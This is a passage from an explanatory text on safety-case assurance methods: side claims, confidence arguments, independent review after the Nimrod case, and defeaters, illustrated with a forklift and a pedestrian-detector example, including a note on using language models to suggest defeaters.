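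Bloomfield and colleagues use a notation that is harder to leave empty. It attaches a "side claim" to each step of the argument, stating why the step is valid. Unlike a GSN justification, a side claim needs its own support. If J5.1 were a side claim, the team would have to support it with the sample-size calculation and the comparison with real dusk frames. People can still leave side claims out. Bloomfield and colleagues omit many from their own outlines to save space, noting that a real application would need them.

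#### Confidence arguments

An assurance claim point beside the forklift team's independence report would require the team to argue that the report is relevant and trustworthy, which would be hard to do for an organisation chart.

The weakness is that a team can reuse one paragraph about competent staff and an approved quality system at every one of these points, and a safety case can have dozens. A confidence score is no better protection, and a team may write "confidence: 0.97" beside a goal just as mechanically. Graydon and Holloway know of little evidence that practitioners would get trustworthy results from any proposed method of calculating confidence. They observe that proponents usually offer one example with a plausible answer instead of a controlled experiment.

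#### Independent review

A reviewer who reads the evidence can catch all four forms of the failure, but QinetiQ, the independent adviser on the Nimrod, had not read the reports it signed off. The problem was known before Nimrod. Haddon-Cave quotes a former railway inspector who told the Ladbroke Grove rail crash inquiry that audits tended to "chase paper trails", and that people seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate.

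Even diligent reviewers miss many fallacies. In the airspace case, one of Greenwell's reviewers found ten and the other found eight, but only four were the same. Biologists estimate the size of an animal population from the overlap between two catches, and their method gives a total of 10 × 8 / 4, or about 20 fallacies. The reviewers found 14 between them, so they may have missed about six. The estimate is rough because it assumes that they worked independently and that every fallacy was equally easy to spot, but it suggests that one reviewer is too few for an important argument.

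Adding reviewers is expensive. Yuan, Manandhar and colleagues, in *Automatically Detecting Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, describe manual review as labour-intensive work for costly experts and want software to share it. Checklists are cheaper. The UK's nuclear regulator, ONR, gives its inspectors a guide whose appendices list common problems and the shortcomings and traps from the Nimrod Review. Inspectors can use such a list to remember what to look for, but they can also tick every item in a hurry without opening any test reports.

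The choice of reviewer matters most for finding missing hazards. The military manual says that an argument by one expert in a software tool will never be as robust as one by a team that includes operators and maintainers. In the forklift case, a logician could approve every inference without realizing that a raised load blocks the view ahead, which a warehouse driver would know.

#### Defeaters

A defeater is a stated reason why a claim, an inference or an item of evidence might fail. Bloomfield and colleagues distinguish rebutting defeaters, which are reasons to believe that the claim is false, from undercutting defeaters, which are reasons to doubt it. They suggest looking for defeaters by building a counter-case to refute the claim. They also held two workshops on defeaters with defence staff and outside specialists in autonomous systems. They cite Assurance 2.0, an approach to assurance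 cases, as background to their method. As a team answers each defeater, it adds new claims and evidence to the case.

The pedestrian detector's claim G5.9-PRES shows how this works. The claim is that 5,000 test frames are sufficient to verify the detection requirement PRES. The detector found 1,896 of the 2,000 people in those frames, or 94.8%, and the limit is 93%. An undercutting defeater could be:

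*Some test frames show crossings that also appear in the development data, so the detector may have learned those backgrounds.*

The team can check this by comparing the locations in the two data sets. Suppose it finds that 560 of the 2,000 people were at shared crossings.

| Crossings | People | Detected | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared with the development data | 560 | 551 | 98.4% |
| New to the detector | 1,440 | 1,345 | 93.4% |
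| All | 2,000 | 1,896 | 94.8% |

At the new crossings, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 92.1% to 94.7%, which includes rates that fail the requirement. The detector had seemed to pass clearly, but the defeater makes that uncertain without showing that the detector is inadequate. To resolve this, the team could film at more crossings and add a sub-goal under G5.9 that no crossing in the test frames appears in the development data. A rebutting defeater would need direct evidence of failure, such as a trial in which the detector found only 90% of people.

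Either the original result or the weaker one would have fitted the box for Sn5.2. The two results differed because of a doubt that someone could check against the data.

Answering a defeater rarely removes all doubt, so the team also has to judge what remains. Bloomfield and colleagues offer a pattern in which the remaining doubts reduce confidence in a claim and a side claim explains how. They describe calculating the reduction as a research topic and expect many teams to make a qualitative judgement that no significant doubt is left.

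Teams can also fill in defeaters mechanically. The example sources of doubt in the 2021 templates include an incomplete case, personal bias and insufficient test coverage. These are good starting points, but they apply to every safety case, and a team could answer all of them with "addressed by review". *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2025) offers a broader classification. It could help a team think of doubts it would otherwise miss, though the team could also treat it as another set of headings to fill in.

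The same applies to defeaters from a language model. A model can produce 50 in a minute, and some may be doubts that the team had overlooked. But if the prompt contains only the GSN diagram, the model has no information about which crossings the team filmed, so it can at most suggest that the two data sets might overlap. Someone with access to the logs has to check. It is useful to require that every defeater include an observation that would confirm it. The team should also record what changed in response to each one. If the team closes 40 defeaters without running a new test or revising a requirement, a reviewer has good reason to reopen several of them.
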